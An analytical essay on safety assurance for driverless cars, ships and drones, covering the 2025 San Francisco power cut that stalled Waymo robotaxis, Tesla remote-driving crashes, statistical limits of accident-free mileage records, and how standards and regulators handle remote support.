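On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer.

Traffic lights began to fail around noon, and for several hours the cars had little difficulty. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests rose far above their usual level, according to a regulatory filing by Waymo (2026). Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions where the lights were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

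At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually continued by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve, which fits the remaining 4%. Its summary also mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stops, not cars. Waymo adds that some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

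The stops still caused harm. According to the SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. In one case, the city waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond.

The power cut caused several safeguards to fail together. It disabled the traffic lights, so the cars needed more help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the cut also affected mobile phone networks. By about 3 p.m. it had reached Waymo's own facilities. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars.

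An engineer analysing one car would probably have rated "waits for confirmation at a dark light" as a minor delay. The danger appears only when the analysis covers the whole fleet and the people who answer its requests. A HAZOP team could find it by applying the guide word "more" to those requests. A workload calculation like the one for the ferries in fog would also reveal it. Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, reports that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the remote system treats every car separately.

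Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and says they worked well in smaller power cuts. The arrangement stopped working because the fleet had grown, not because the cars had become worse at handling dark traffic lights. There had been a milder warning in June 2022, when more than half a dozen robotaxis stopped in a San Francisco street and blocked it for a couple of hours. Thieme and colleagues discuss that incident in the Dublin workshop proceedings.

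Waymo now has an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and can mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. It declined to tell city officials how many cars it has per remote operator, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the changes are enough. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reported that gridlock in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 had again led to towing. This does not show that the fixes failed, because they were designed for power cuts.

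### Crashes with a remote person driving

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car themselves, whereas Waymo's answer questions while the car does the driving. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says that rival services typically use remote staff only as advisers.

By July 2026, Tesla had reported three crashes with a remote operator in control:

| Date | Why the operator took over | What the car hit | Speed |
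|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The car would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The safety monitor in the car asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| Reported in July 2026 | The car had stopped on a dead-end road in Houston | A tree stump, after driving onto a grassy slope | 2 mph |

As Electrek (2026) points out, in all three crashes the automated system got stuck, a person took over remotely, and that person crashed the car. In terms of the redundancy calculations, the operator is in series with the link and the steering, so each takeover adds ways to fail. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether delay, a poor camera view or misjudgement was to blame, and each would require a different remedy.

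A conventional analysis should easily identify this hazard. A HAZOP of remote steering would cover late commands, excessive commands and loss of the operator's video. Tesla may well have identified all three and accepted them because the speeds were low, but crash records cannot establish whether it did.

The three crashes also cannot show how dangerous remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators take over. Three crashes in 300 takeovers would be a rate of 1%, while three in 30,000 would be 0.01%. Even if the number of takeovers were known, comparing the rate with ordinary driving would be unfair to the operators, because they get the situations that the software could not handle. The number of crashes may also have risen. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, says that newer federal data show five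 interventions by remote operators, but this needs checking against the crash reports.

### The cases by cause

Most of the cases belong in more than one column.

| Case | Failed part | Wrong behaviour with no failed part | Command and control | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator B, 2006 | Pilot's console locked up | None identified | Switching consoles closed the fuel valve | Loss of the engine also took away the satellite link and transponder |
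| Uber, 2018 | None found | Software did not predict the pedestrian's path | The only operator was distracted, and the company rarely checked | None identified |
| Cruise, 2023 | None found | Software identified a side impact and pulled over | The car moved before remote staff could respond | None identified |
| Waymo, 2025 | City power supply, outside the cars | Cars waited at junctions and blocked traffic | Requests exceeded what staff could answer promptly | One power cut affected traffic lights, phone networks, Waymo's facilities and hundreds of cars |
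| Tesla, 2025–26 | None reported | Cars became stuck | Remote operators steered into obstacles | None reported |

Every case has an entry in the command and control column, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because these cases are well known partly for their unusual division of work between people and machines. A drone that crashes after an ordinary engine failure attracts less attention.

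Tesla's federal crash reports are a less selective sample. The company released descriptions of 17 robotaxi crashes in May 2026, and two of them involved remote driving. So did one of four later crashes that Walford describes, for a total of three out of 21. The other crashes included clipped mirrors and vehicles reversing into the robotaxi. But crash reports are also biased, because they omit incidents without a collision, such as a car blocking an ambulance.

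They also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips after some drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. In October 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists no crashes and notes that the petitioner supplied links to three videos. The allegation is unproven, but if it is correct, the cars probably drove too fast without any part having failed.

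### Hindsight

An analyst who has read about the Cruise crash can easily add "someone is under the car" to an STPA table. Before the crash, that entry would have been one line among hundreds, and a team might have dismissed it. Koopman notes that some Cruise staff used the words "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the software could have tracked the pedestrian through the collision.

Redesigned software also benefits from hindsight. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised system would have correctly identified the Tempe pedestrian and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. That may be true, but the engineers knew which crash they had to prevent, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different pedestrian.

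The best protection against hindsight bias is evidence from before the event. The evidence that the event was foreseeable is strongest for the Predator, given its checklist and the 2004 engine shutdown. It is also strong for Uber, which put an operator in the car because it expected the software to make mistakes. Waymo had experience of smaller power cuts, but not of one this large with so many cars. The evidence is weakest for Cruise. The company had written rules for what its cars should do after different types of collision, but this does not show that anyone had considered a person trapped underneath.

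In the first three of these cases, a better method for finding hazards might have changed little, because the companies already knew the main contributing factors. They lacked a safeguard that did not depend on one person's attention, or a check that the old arrangement still suited a larger fleet. This supports Leveson's proposal to record the assumptions behind a design and monitor them in service, but it is weaker support for replacing FMEA or fault trees.

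### What a record without accidents proves

Operating records include uneventful journeys, so they avoid the bias of studying only famous cases. But a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than many people expect.

Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of p per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is:

P(no accidents) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

If this probability is 5%, then pn is about 3. So after n miles with no accidents, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the rate is below p, the fleet must drive about 3/p miles without an accident.

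People die on American roads at a rate of slightly more than one per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, its operator would need 300 million miles without a death. Each death increases the distance required:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
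| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A safe fleet can easily fail the zero-death test. If its true death rate were half the target, it would average 1.5 deaths in 300 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none.

Frequent events provide evidence of safety sooner than rare ones. Showing that injuries happen less than once per million miles takes 3 million miles without an injury. But a low rate of minor injuries does not guarantee a low rate of deaths, because a car that avoids low-speed collisions might still fail to recognise a person lying in the road.

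Suppose each of the ten harbour ferries makes 40 crossings a day, or 146,000 a year for the fleet. Showing that collisions happen less than once in a million crossings would take more than 20 years without a collision. The record would be even less informative about command and control. If a supervisor steers by hand on one crossing in 100, the fleet has only 1,460 such crossings a year. A year without an accident on those crossings would show only that their accident rate is below about one in 490. The company should therefore count handovers, link failures and requests for help separately, and not rely on total crossings.

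### Published mileage and crash rates

In December 2025, Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of fully autonomous driving. The table applies the rule of three to that record and to two much shorter ones. Only the Cruise row reflects an actual absence of events, because Cruise had no pedestrian injuries before the October 2023 crash. The other two rows assume no events, so they show the most that a perfect record could have proved.

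| Record | Miles | What no events would show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora's driverless trucks, to June 2026 | About 440,000 | Fewer than one event per 147,000 miles |
| Cruise, before October 2023 | About 5 million | Fewer than one pedestrian injury per 1.7 million miles |
| Waymo, to December 2025 | About 100 million | Fewer than one event per 33 million miles |

Waymo would therefore have needed about three times its December 2025 mileage to pass the zero-death test, and Aurora almost 700 times its June 2026 mileage. Mileage alone cannot yet show that deaths are rarer than with human drivers, though this does not mean that either fleet is dangerous. Thieme and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 and suggested comparing how autonomous and human drivers behave in the same situation. That requires much less mileage, but analysts must first choose which human driver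 to use as the standard.

Waymo says it has a record of improving road safety. But Walford reports that a research programme at Hunter College in New York found that crashes causing serious injury or death were 1.5 times as frequent for Waymo's cars nationwide as for New York City's taxi and other for-hire drivers. In the San Francisco Bay Area, the rate was more than three times as high.

The two claims can differ because they use different comparisons. New York's for-hire drivers are professionals who often work in slow, crowded traffic, where crashes may be less severe. Most of Waymo's cars drive elsewhere. Comparing the robotaxis with all drivers on the same streets could give a different answer, as could excluding crashes that another driver caused. But excluding those crashes would hide any tendency of the robotaxis to brake unexpectedly.

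The ratio is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. If the ratio of 1.5 came from ten serious Waymo crashes, the 95% range would run from about 0.7 to 2.8, even if the human rate were known exactly, so Waymo could be safer than human drivers or much more dangerous. With 100 crashes, the range would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.8. Waymo's own comparisons need the same scrutiny, and the company has a commercial interest in the result.

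### Updates, new places and fleet-wide events

The rule of three assumes that every mile tests the same system under the same conditions. Driverless fleets break this assumption in at least three ways.

Software updates change the system, so mileage from one version may not apply to the next. If a fleet drives 10 million miles a month and receives a major update every two months, each version completes 20 million miles, enough to show at best that deaths are rarer than 15 per 100 million miles. Ignoring all earlier mileage would be too strict, because an update usually leaves most of the software unchanged. But a company that counts the old miles in full assumes that the update did not make the system less safe, and it needs separate tests to support that assumption.

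New places and types of road have a similar effect. Waymo's cars had driven many miles before the company suspended freeway trips because of the construction zones. Miles on city streets could not have shown how the cars would behave at roadworks on a freeway. If a fleet expands quickly, its average can also hide a bad result in one city, because most of its miles come from older, better-known areas.

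The third problem is the most serious for command and control. Crashes of separate cars are often roughly independent, but the stops in San Francisco were not. One power cut contributed to hundreds of them in a single afternoon. Counting 1,593 separate stops would greatly overstate the evidence, because they are evidence of how the fleet handled only one large power cut. Similarly, 100 million ordinary miles may include no earthquake that damages both the roads and the phone network.

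Analysts should count years instead of miles for such events. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet-wide breakdown happens less than once in ten years, a company would need 30 years without one, and its fleet, software and staffing would have to stay much the same throughout. Operators cannot wait that long, but they can rehearse the event, for example by sending their remote staff a simulated surge of requests with one communication network switched off and measuring how many cars reach a safe place without blocking the road.

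## What standards and regulators have kept and added

Regulators cannot wait decades for a fleet to build up a clean accident record, so they have to approve it on other evidence. Their rules show which evidence they consider good enough, but not whether they are right. Committees write most of these rules by compromise, so a subject may be missing because the members could not agree on it rather than because it poses no risk.

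### Standards for road vehicles

Car makers still start with ISO 26262. Its safety ratings (ASILs) depend partly on how well a driver could control a fault. The standard also has detailed rules on redundancy. Engineers can replace one ASIL D channel with two ASIL B channels, but only if they show that the two are sufficiently independent. These rules work well for a driverless car's brakes, but they don't help when camera software runs as designed and mistakes a pedestrian for something else.

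ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). A SOTIF hazard arises without a fault, because the system's specification or performance is not good enough. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger one, such as low sun shining into a camera, and for ways people might misuse the system. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce known hazards by changing the design or restricting how the system is used, and they test to find unknown ones. ISO 26262 still applies to faults, so a developer needs both standards.

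A SOTIF team could treat a late or blurred picture on a remote supervisor's screen as a triggering condition, but the team would first have to decide that the control centre is part of the system.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, is for vehicles and other products that operate without a human driver. The developer must write a safety case for the product's whole life. The standard gives long lists of topics the safety case must address, including interaction with people, data networks and dependability, but does not prescribe a method or a pass mark. The developer also chooses indicators to show whether the claims in the safety case still hold once the product is in service, which is close to Leveson's proposal to record assumptions and monitor them. An independent assessor checks the argument. The result depends heavily on that assessor, because a well-written argument can hide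 weak evidence.

ISO/TS 5083 followed in 2025. It combines functional safety, SOTIF and cybersecurity in one approach to designing and testing Level 3 and 4 vehicles. ISO issued it as a technical specification, a format it uses for subjects that are still developing.

### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There were two votes because two international agreements cover different groups of countries. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle made in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement but take part in the 1998 agreement,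 which lets each country decide how much of a global rule to adopt.

The version for the 1958 agreement is UN Regulation 185. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 members of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object. Officials expect it to take effect in January 2027.

The new regulation does not replace the old ones. By June 2026, expert groups had proposed 92 amendments to adapt 88 existing UN vehicle regulations to automated vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules. The amendments cover matters such as test modes and passenger monitoring.

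The additions concern how a manufacturer proves that the driving system is safe. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes five main ones:

- a safety management system that covers development, production and use, with internal and external audits
- a safety case
- evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads
- monitoring of vehicles in service, with reports to the authorities
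- a recorder for data about automated driving

The draft sets no numerical limits on performance. One requirement, for example, is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, but draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it, without favouring any one approach. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with quite different drivers, and the conflicting claims about Waymo's crash rate show that this choice can change the result.

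The regulation requires manufacturers to explain their approach to redundancy rather than provide a fixed number of channels. Under a June amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must describe how the system responds to failures, whether by a fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of some automated functions. This gives designers freedom, but an approval authority needs enough expertise to notice when supposedly diverse systems share a component, such as a power supply.

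AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the regulation separates features that need a person ready to take over from those that do not. If that person does not respond, or there is no such person, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition". Using "mitigated" instead of "minimal" partly meets Koopman's objection that a stable stop does not always minimise risk. But the drafters removed text on choosing a stopping place from one part of their guidance, and postponed a harder case in which a vehicle stops safely and is then involved in a collision because of where it stopped.

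Required monitoring of vehicles in service could reveal problems before anyone is hurt, if the authorities choose the right measures. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission paper tested two measures, distance to the vehicle ahead and time to collision, on a large American collection of ordinary driving that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance was better at telling crashes from normal driving, scoring 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both measures describe how a vehicle follows others, so neither would have shown that Waymo's remote staff were about to receive more requests than they could answer.

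### Remote support in the UN rules

The word "remote" appears 19 times in the UN regulation, but the text defines only "remote termination", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*. In October 2026 the United Kingdom proposed sorting the various terms into four categories:

| Category | What the remote person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until further notice | A company grounds its fleet after a crash |
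| Remote fleet management | Watches the vehicles without driving them | A ferry supervisor checks all ten positions |
| Remote assistance | Gives information while the vehicle drives itself | Waymo's staff confirm that a car may cross a dark junction |
| Remote driving | Drives the vehicle | Tesla's staff steer a car that is stuck |

These differences matter because each category fails differently. Delay matters most in remote driving, and understaffing matters most in remote assistance.

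According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working group lists remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects its first version does not address. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says only that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, that the vehicle still does all the driving during either, and that this is a developing area. It refers manufacturers to other documents for more detail, including an ISO specification that was not yet finished.

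The rules still allow manufacturers to depend on remote staff. Under draft guidance, a manufacturer may use remote intervention to make a vehicle follow instructions from police or other road safety officials, such as an order to move out of the way. A vehicle that can obey a firefighter only through a remote worker needs a working link and a free worker when both may be scarce, as in the San Francisco power cut.

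The British paper suggests a possible new requirement for what a vehicle must do when the remote support it expects does not arrive. The group that will work on such proposals has until January 2029 to deliver them. In the meantime, approval authorities can rely on general provisions, such as the one against unreasonable disruption of traffic. A thorough authority could use these to ask how many vehicles each remote worker supports, but another could approve a similar vehicle without asking.

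The rules for handing control to a person are also unfinished. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed requiring the automated system to keep safe control until the transfer is complete, and allowing it to take back more control if the person drives unsafely. The ferry supervisors' "return steering" command needs the same rule. But the proposal concerns a person inside the vehicle, and would need adapting for a remote driver who sees the road on delayed video.

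Standards bodies have gone further for simple vehicles. BSI's *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems* applies to low-speed vehicles on predefined routes and covers remote monitoring, remote assistance and, under very limited conditions, remote driving. It sets performance requirements and tests, and specifies which data the vehicle and the support centre exchange, but not the communication protocols. A fixed route makes remote support easier because engineers can measure the signal along all of it.

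### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles to federal standards, which the law requires to be specific and objective. Sidley contrasts this with the UN safety case, which allows a manufacturer to argue that its system is free from unreasonable risk. The UN's global rule does not automatically change American law, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into its own regulations. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country that cannot adopt the rule must give the UN its reasons in writing.

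NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* describes research on how 81 existing agency standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with automated driving. Like the UN's review of its own regulations, this research starts from the assumption that most of the old requirements are worth keeping.

NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance to address the new problems. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that will run for a year or more. The proposed chapters include safety cases, safety management, emergency crews, work zones, and "Remote Assistance and Operational Oversight". Claims Journal reported in July that the government has also begun to write binding rules aimed at mishaps with autonomous cars.

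Some parts of command and control are difficult to regulate because standards must be objective. "The company must have enough remote staff" is too vague to test. "The vehicle must leave the traffic lane within two minutes of losing its link" could be tested, but following it would be dangerous if a pedestrian were trapped underneath. A safety case can deal with such exceptions but is harder to enforce.

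According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that the Chinese regulation was based on the UN's draft global rule, with additional and more detailed provisions. The draft UN guidance also draws on Chinese standards, listing those for functional safety and SOTIF among its references.

### The code for autonomous ships

The MASS Code supplements SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, and applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). An autonomous cargo ship therefore still has to meet ordinary requirements such as those for fire protection and stability. The draft chapters that Marine Link lists cover familiar subjects such as anchoring and cargo, along with software principles, alert management, connectivity and remote operations.

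DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) describes the code as goal-based, meaning it states what a ship must achieve and leaves room for different technical solutions. A shipowner might satisfy a communication goal with two satellite networks, or with one network and a ship that can operate safely on its own for a day. The flag administration, the national authority that registers the ship, has to decide whether either solution is enough.

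The IMO adapted older rules to cover remote operations centres. Under the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, the officer in charge of navigation must be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that the new code allows an administration to designate the remote operations centre as such a location, so an officer ashore can meet the requirement.

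This solves a legal problem but not the technical one. If the screen goes blank, an officer in a chartroom can walk a few steps and look out of the window, but an officer in a remote centre can no longer see the sea at all. A safety assessor should therefore treat the link as part of the ship's lookout, whatever the room's legal status.

Under the other clause, administrations "may" consider the convention's training and watchkeeping standards for staff in the centre. One country could therefore require a fully qualified navigator while another accepts someone with different training. In the trial by Veitch and colleagues, navigators did no better than video gamers, which gives some support for leaving the qualification open, though the sessions were much shorter than a watch.

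The IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code before making it mandatory. It expects to adopt the mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to gCaptain, an earlier review of the law left matters unresolved, including the legal role of the master and the responsibilities of remote operators. The trial period will produce useful evidence on these matters only if administrations collect records of handovers, lost links and workload as well as accidents.

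### Airliners and drones

ARP4761, the conventional safety assessment process for civil aircraft, starts with functional hazard analysis. Engineers then set safety requirements for the design and check that the finished systems meet them, using fault trees and FMEA along the way. SAE International revised the process in 2023, adding methods for tracing how one failure spreads through connected systems.

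The aviation document covers redundancy more thoroughly than any other in this comparison. Aviation regulators do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers must also look for common causes of failure by checking what else is in the same compartment, what a burst tyre or a bird could hit, and whether two channels contain the same software error. A C2 link fits easily into this process. The team would include "the link is lost" and "the aircraft accepts a corrupted command" among the failures to assess. The process gives less help in deciding how many aircraft one pilot can supervise.

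Most drone operators could not afford such an assessment for every aircraft. An international group of aviation authorities developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which starts from the planned flight instead. The operator rates the risk to people on the ground and the risk of meeting other aircraft. A table combines the two ratings into one of six levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. European regulators accept SORA as a way to comply with their drone rules.

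Version 2.0 has 24 safety objectives, and one of them concerns the communication link:

| SORA level | Demand on the link |
|---|---|
| I | Optional |
| II and III | Low: the link suits the flight, and the pilot can monitor its performance throughout |
| IV | Medium: as for low, with supporting evidence |
| V and VI | High: also licensed radio frequencies and a check by a third party |

Suppose a drone has a ground risk rating of 4 on SORA's scale and operates where other aircraft are rare. Its flight is at level III, so the operator can simply declare that the link is adequate. If the same drone, with the same radio, is rerouted over a more populated area and the rating rises to 5, the flight moves to level IV and the operator has to provide evidence that the link is adequate.

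SORA also covers what would happen if the drone left its planned area. Where the surroundings are particularly sensitive, for example because there is a crowd next to the flight area, no single failure of the drone or an outside system supporting it may take it beyond the safety buffer. This is similar to the rule for airliners, but it applies only where the consequences justify it.

SORA's broad categories make it quick to use but hide differences between drones. Two drones can both satisfy the requirement for a suitable link even if one would land safely after losing it and the other, like the Predator, would circle until it ran out of fuel. The operator's emergency procedures have to cover that difference. JARUS, the group behind SORA, published version 2.5 in 2024 with the same basic approach.

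### SACE and SCSC-153B

Two British guides apply to any industry. Both are explicit that they add to existing practice. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, assume that a company already has a safety process, with features drawn from aviation practice. These include tracing safety requirements from one level of the design to the next and looking for common-cause failures throughout. Hawkins and colleagues then describe eight stages that change or extend this process:

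| Stage | What the team does | Example on the ferries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Defines what the system does by itself, and where | Ferries cross alone in light winds, but a supervisor docks them in strong crosswinds |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Examines the system's decisions and its interactions with its surroundings | A ferry decides that a kayak is driftwood |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specifies how the system must behave to keep those scenarios safe | A ferry slows down for anything it cannot identify |
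| 4. Safety requirements | Turns that behaviour into requirements for the design | A ferry halves its speed within five seconds |
| 5. Design | Shows that each level of the design meets the requirements | The stop command can reach the motors without the navigation computer |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Looks for dangerous failures in the chosen design | One power supply serves both links |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Plans how the system notices that it has left its limits, and what it does then | A ferry detects fog and waits outside the channel |
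| 8. Verification | Tests the system and justifies the choice of tests | The company tries the ferries in simulated fog and in the real harbour |

In Stage 2 the team examines what a working system might decide, and it does not turn to failures until Stage 6, which is a different order from an analysis built around FMEA. This meets part of Leveson's criticism, because the team considers early on that software can make a dangerous decision without failing. The team still carries out the familiar search for failures and common causes.

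Human takeover is covered mainly in Stage 7. Hawkins and colleagues count planned control by a human operator as operation outside the autonomous context, and the safety case must show that the system remains safe during it. For the ferries, this would put manual docking in a crosswind in the same category as unexpected fog. That is useful if it leads the team to examine the transfer of control in both directions, but it could also encourage a company to treat manual docking as an exception even though supervisors do it every windy day.

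SACE does not cover three subjects that matter for a fleet: safety work after the system enters service, the extra problems of several autonomous systems working together, and legal and ethical questions. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. A company could therefore complete all eight stages for one ferry without establishing whether two supervisors can handle ten ferries.

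In its guide SCSC-153B, the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists objectives at three levels: the computation, such as a trained image classifier; the architecture around it; and the whole platform, such as a car. Users do not have to follow a particular process, but they should provide evidence that they have met each objective or justify treating it lightly.

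One architecture objective is that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." If a ferry's camera picks up something that was not in its training images, such as an inflatable swan, the software may fail to identify it, but the ferry must still behave safely. A platform objective requires the developer to define acceptably safe behaviour. A ferry team would look for objectives about the ferry's supervisors in the platform level's sections on people, other systems and the environment.

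However, the guide treats a platform as typically one vehicle, not a group of cooperating vehicles, and leaves staff competence to the organisation. Its writers had used the objectives on several projects, and as a result clarified one and removed another that proved unnecessary. But the guide still describes the objectives as having a stronger basis in theory than in practice and as not yet "proven through use".

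### The documents compared

| Document | Kept from older practice | Added | Remote operation and lost links | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, FMEA, fault trees | Safety ratings for car functions | Assumes a driver | Two lower-rated channels may replace one if independent |
| ISO 21448 (SOTIF) | ISO 26262 for faults | Hazards without a fault | A poor remote picture can be a triggering condition | Different sensors can cover each other's weaknesses |
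| UL 4600 | The safety case and existing methods | Lists of required topics, indicators in service | The argument must cover people and networks | The developer must justify what it relies on |
| ISO/TS 5083 | ISO 26262 and SOTIF | One approach to design and testing at Levels 3 and 4 | Depends on the developer's safety concept | Builds on the ISO 26262 rules |
| UN rules, also the basis for China's | 88 older regulations, with amendments | Audited safety management, safety case, monitoring | Defines only remote termination | The manufacturer describes its response to failures |
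| US rules | Specific, testable vehicle standards | Voluntary guidance, in preparation | A planned chapter of the guidance | Mainly in standards for particular equipment |
| MASS Code | SOLAS, watchkeeping rules | Chapters on software, connectivity and remote operations | A centre ashore can count as next to the bridge | Goals, with the means left open |
| ARP4761 | Fault trees, FMEA | Tracing failures across systems | Treats a lost link as a failure to assess | Detailed search for common causes |
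| SORA | Aviation safety practice | Requirements that depend on the flight | Stricter link requirements at higher risk | No single failure may take the drone past its buffer, where the surroundings are sensitive |
| SACE | The company's existing safety process | Decisions, context, operation outside limits | Control by an operator falls under Stage 7 | Common-cause analysis at every level |
| SCSC-153B | General standards and safety management | Objectives for learned software and its platform | A section on people, but not on staff competence | Objectives for tolerating faults |

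Each of these institutions kept its old safety methods but changed or added to them. These eleven decisions are weaker evidence for extending the old methods than they would be if they were independent, because several of the documents refer to one another, the same experts sit on many committees, and regulators have practical reasons to keep rules their staff already know how to enforce.

### Gaps and burdens

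This layering can leave some subjects uncovered. SACE leaves in-service safety to the company's operational process, SCSC-153B leaves staffing to the organisation, and the UN rules leave remote assistance to a later phase. A developer could follow all three and still set no limit on how many vehicles one supervisor oversees. The gap is easy to miss because each document gives a reasonable explanation for the subject it leaves out.

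Regulators keep adding requirements. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed a management system for artificial intelligence, alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. A month earlier, industry groups had warned that a different proposal could force manufacturers to have the same management system approved two or three times. A large car maker has a department for such work, but a start-up with 20 engineers may have to take some of them off the safety problems themselves. Differences between countries add to the work, although the UN rules should reduce them, according to the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

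The usual argument against starting again is that it would discard methods whose strengths and weaknesses engineers already know. Any new framework would still need ARP4761's search for common causes, for example. A single new document would not guarantee complete coverage either. The United Kingdom has already found requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment instructions, and assessment instructions for things the regulation does not require. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

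This reply is convincing about the methods but less so about the burden, because a regulator can keep fault trees and still reduce duplication. SORA does this by requiring little of low-risk flights. Another British paper to the UN group considers approving an automated driving system as a separate product, so that a small supplier could have it assessed once and sell it to several vehicle makers. The paper also lists the drawbacks: the requirements are hard to split between the companies, a supplier might withhold information, and legal responsibility may be unclear.

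The ferry company would have the same difficulty if it bought its navigation software from one firm and its control centre from another. The software firm could show that its system requests help in time, and the control centre firm could show that supervisors answer within a minute. Both claims could be true for one ferry on a quiet day, but someone would still have to test ten ferries requesting help at once, and the contracts might not specify who is responsible for that test.
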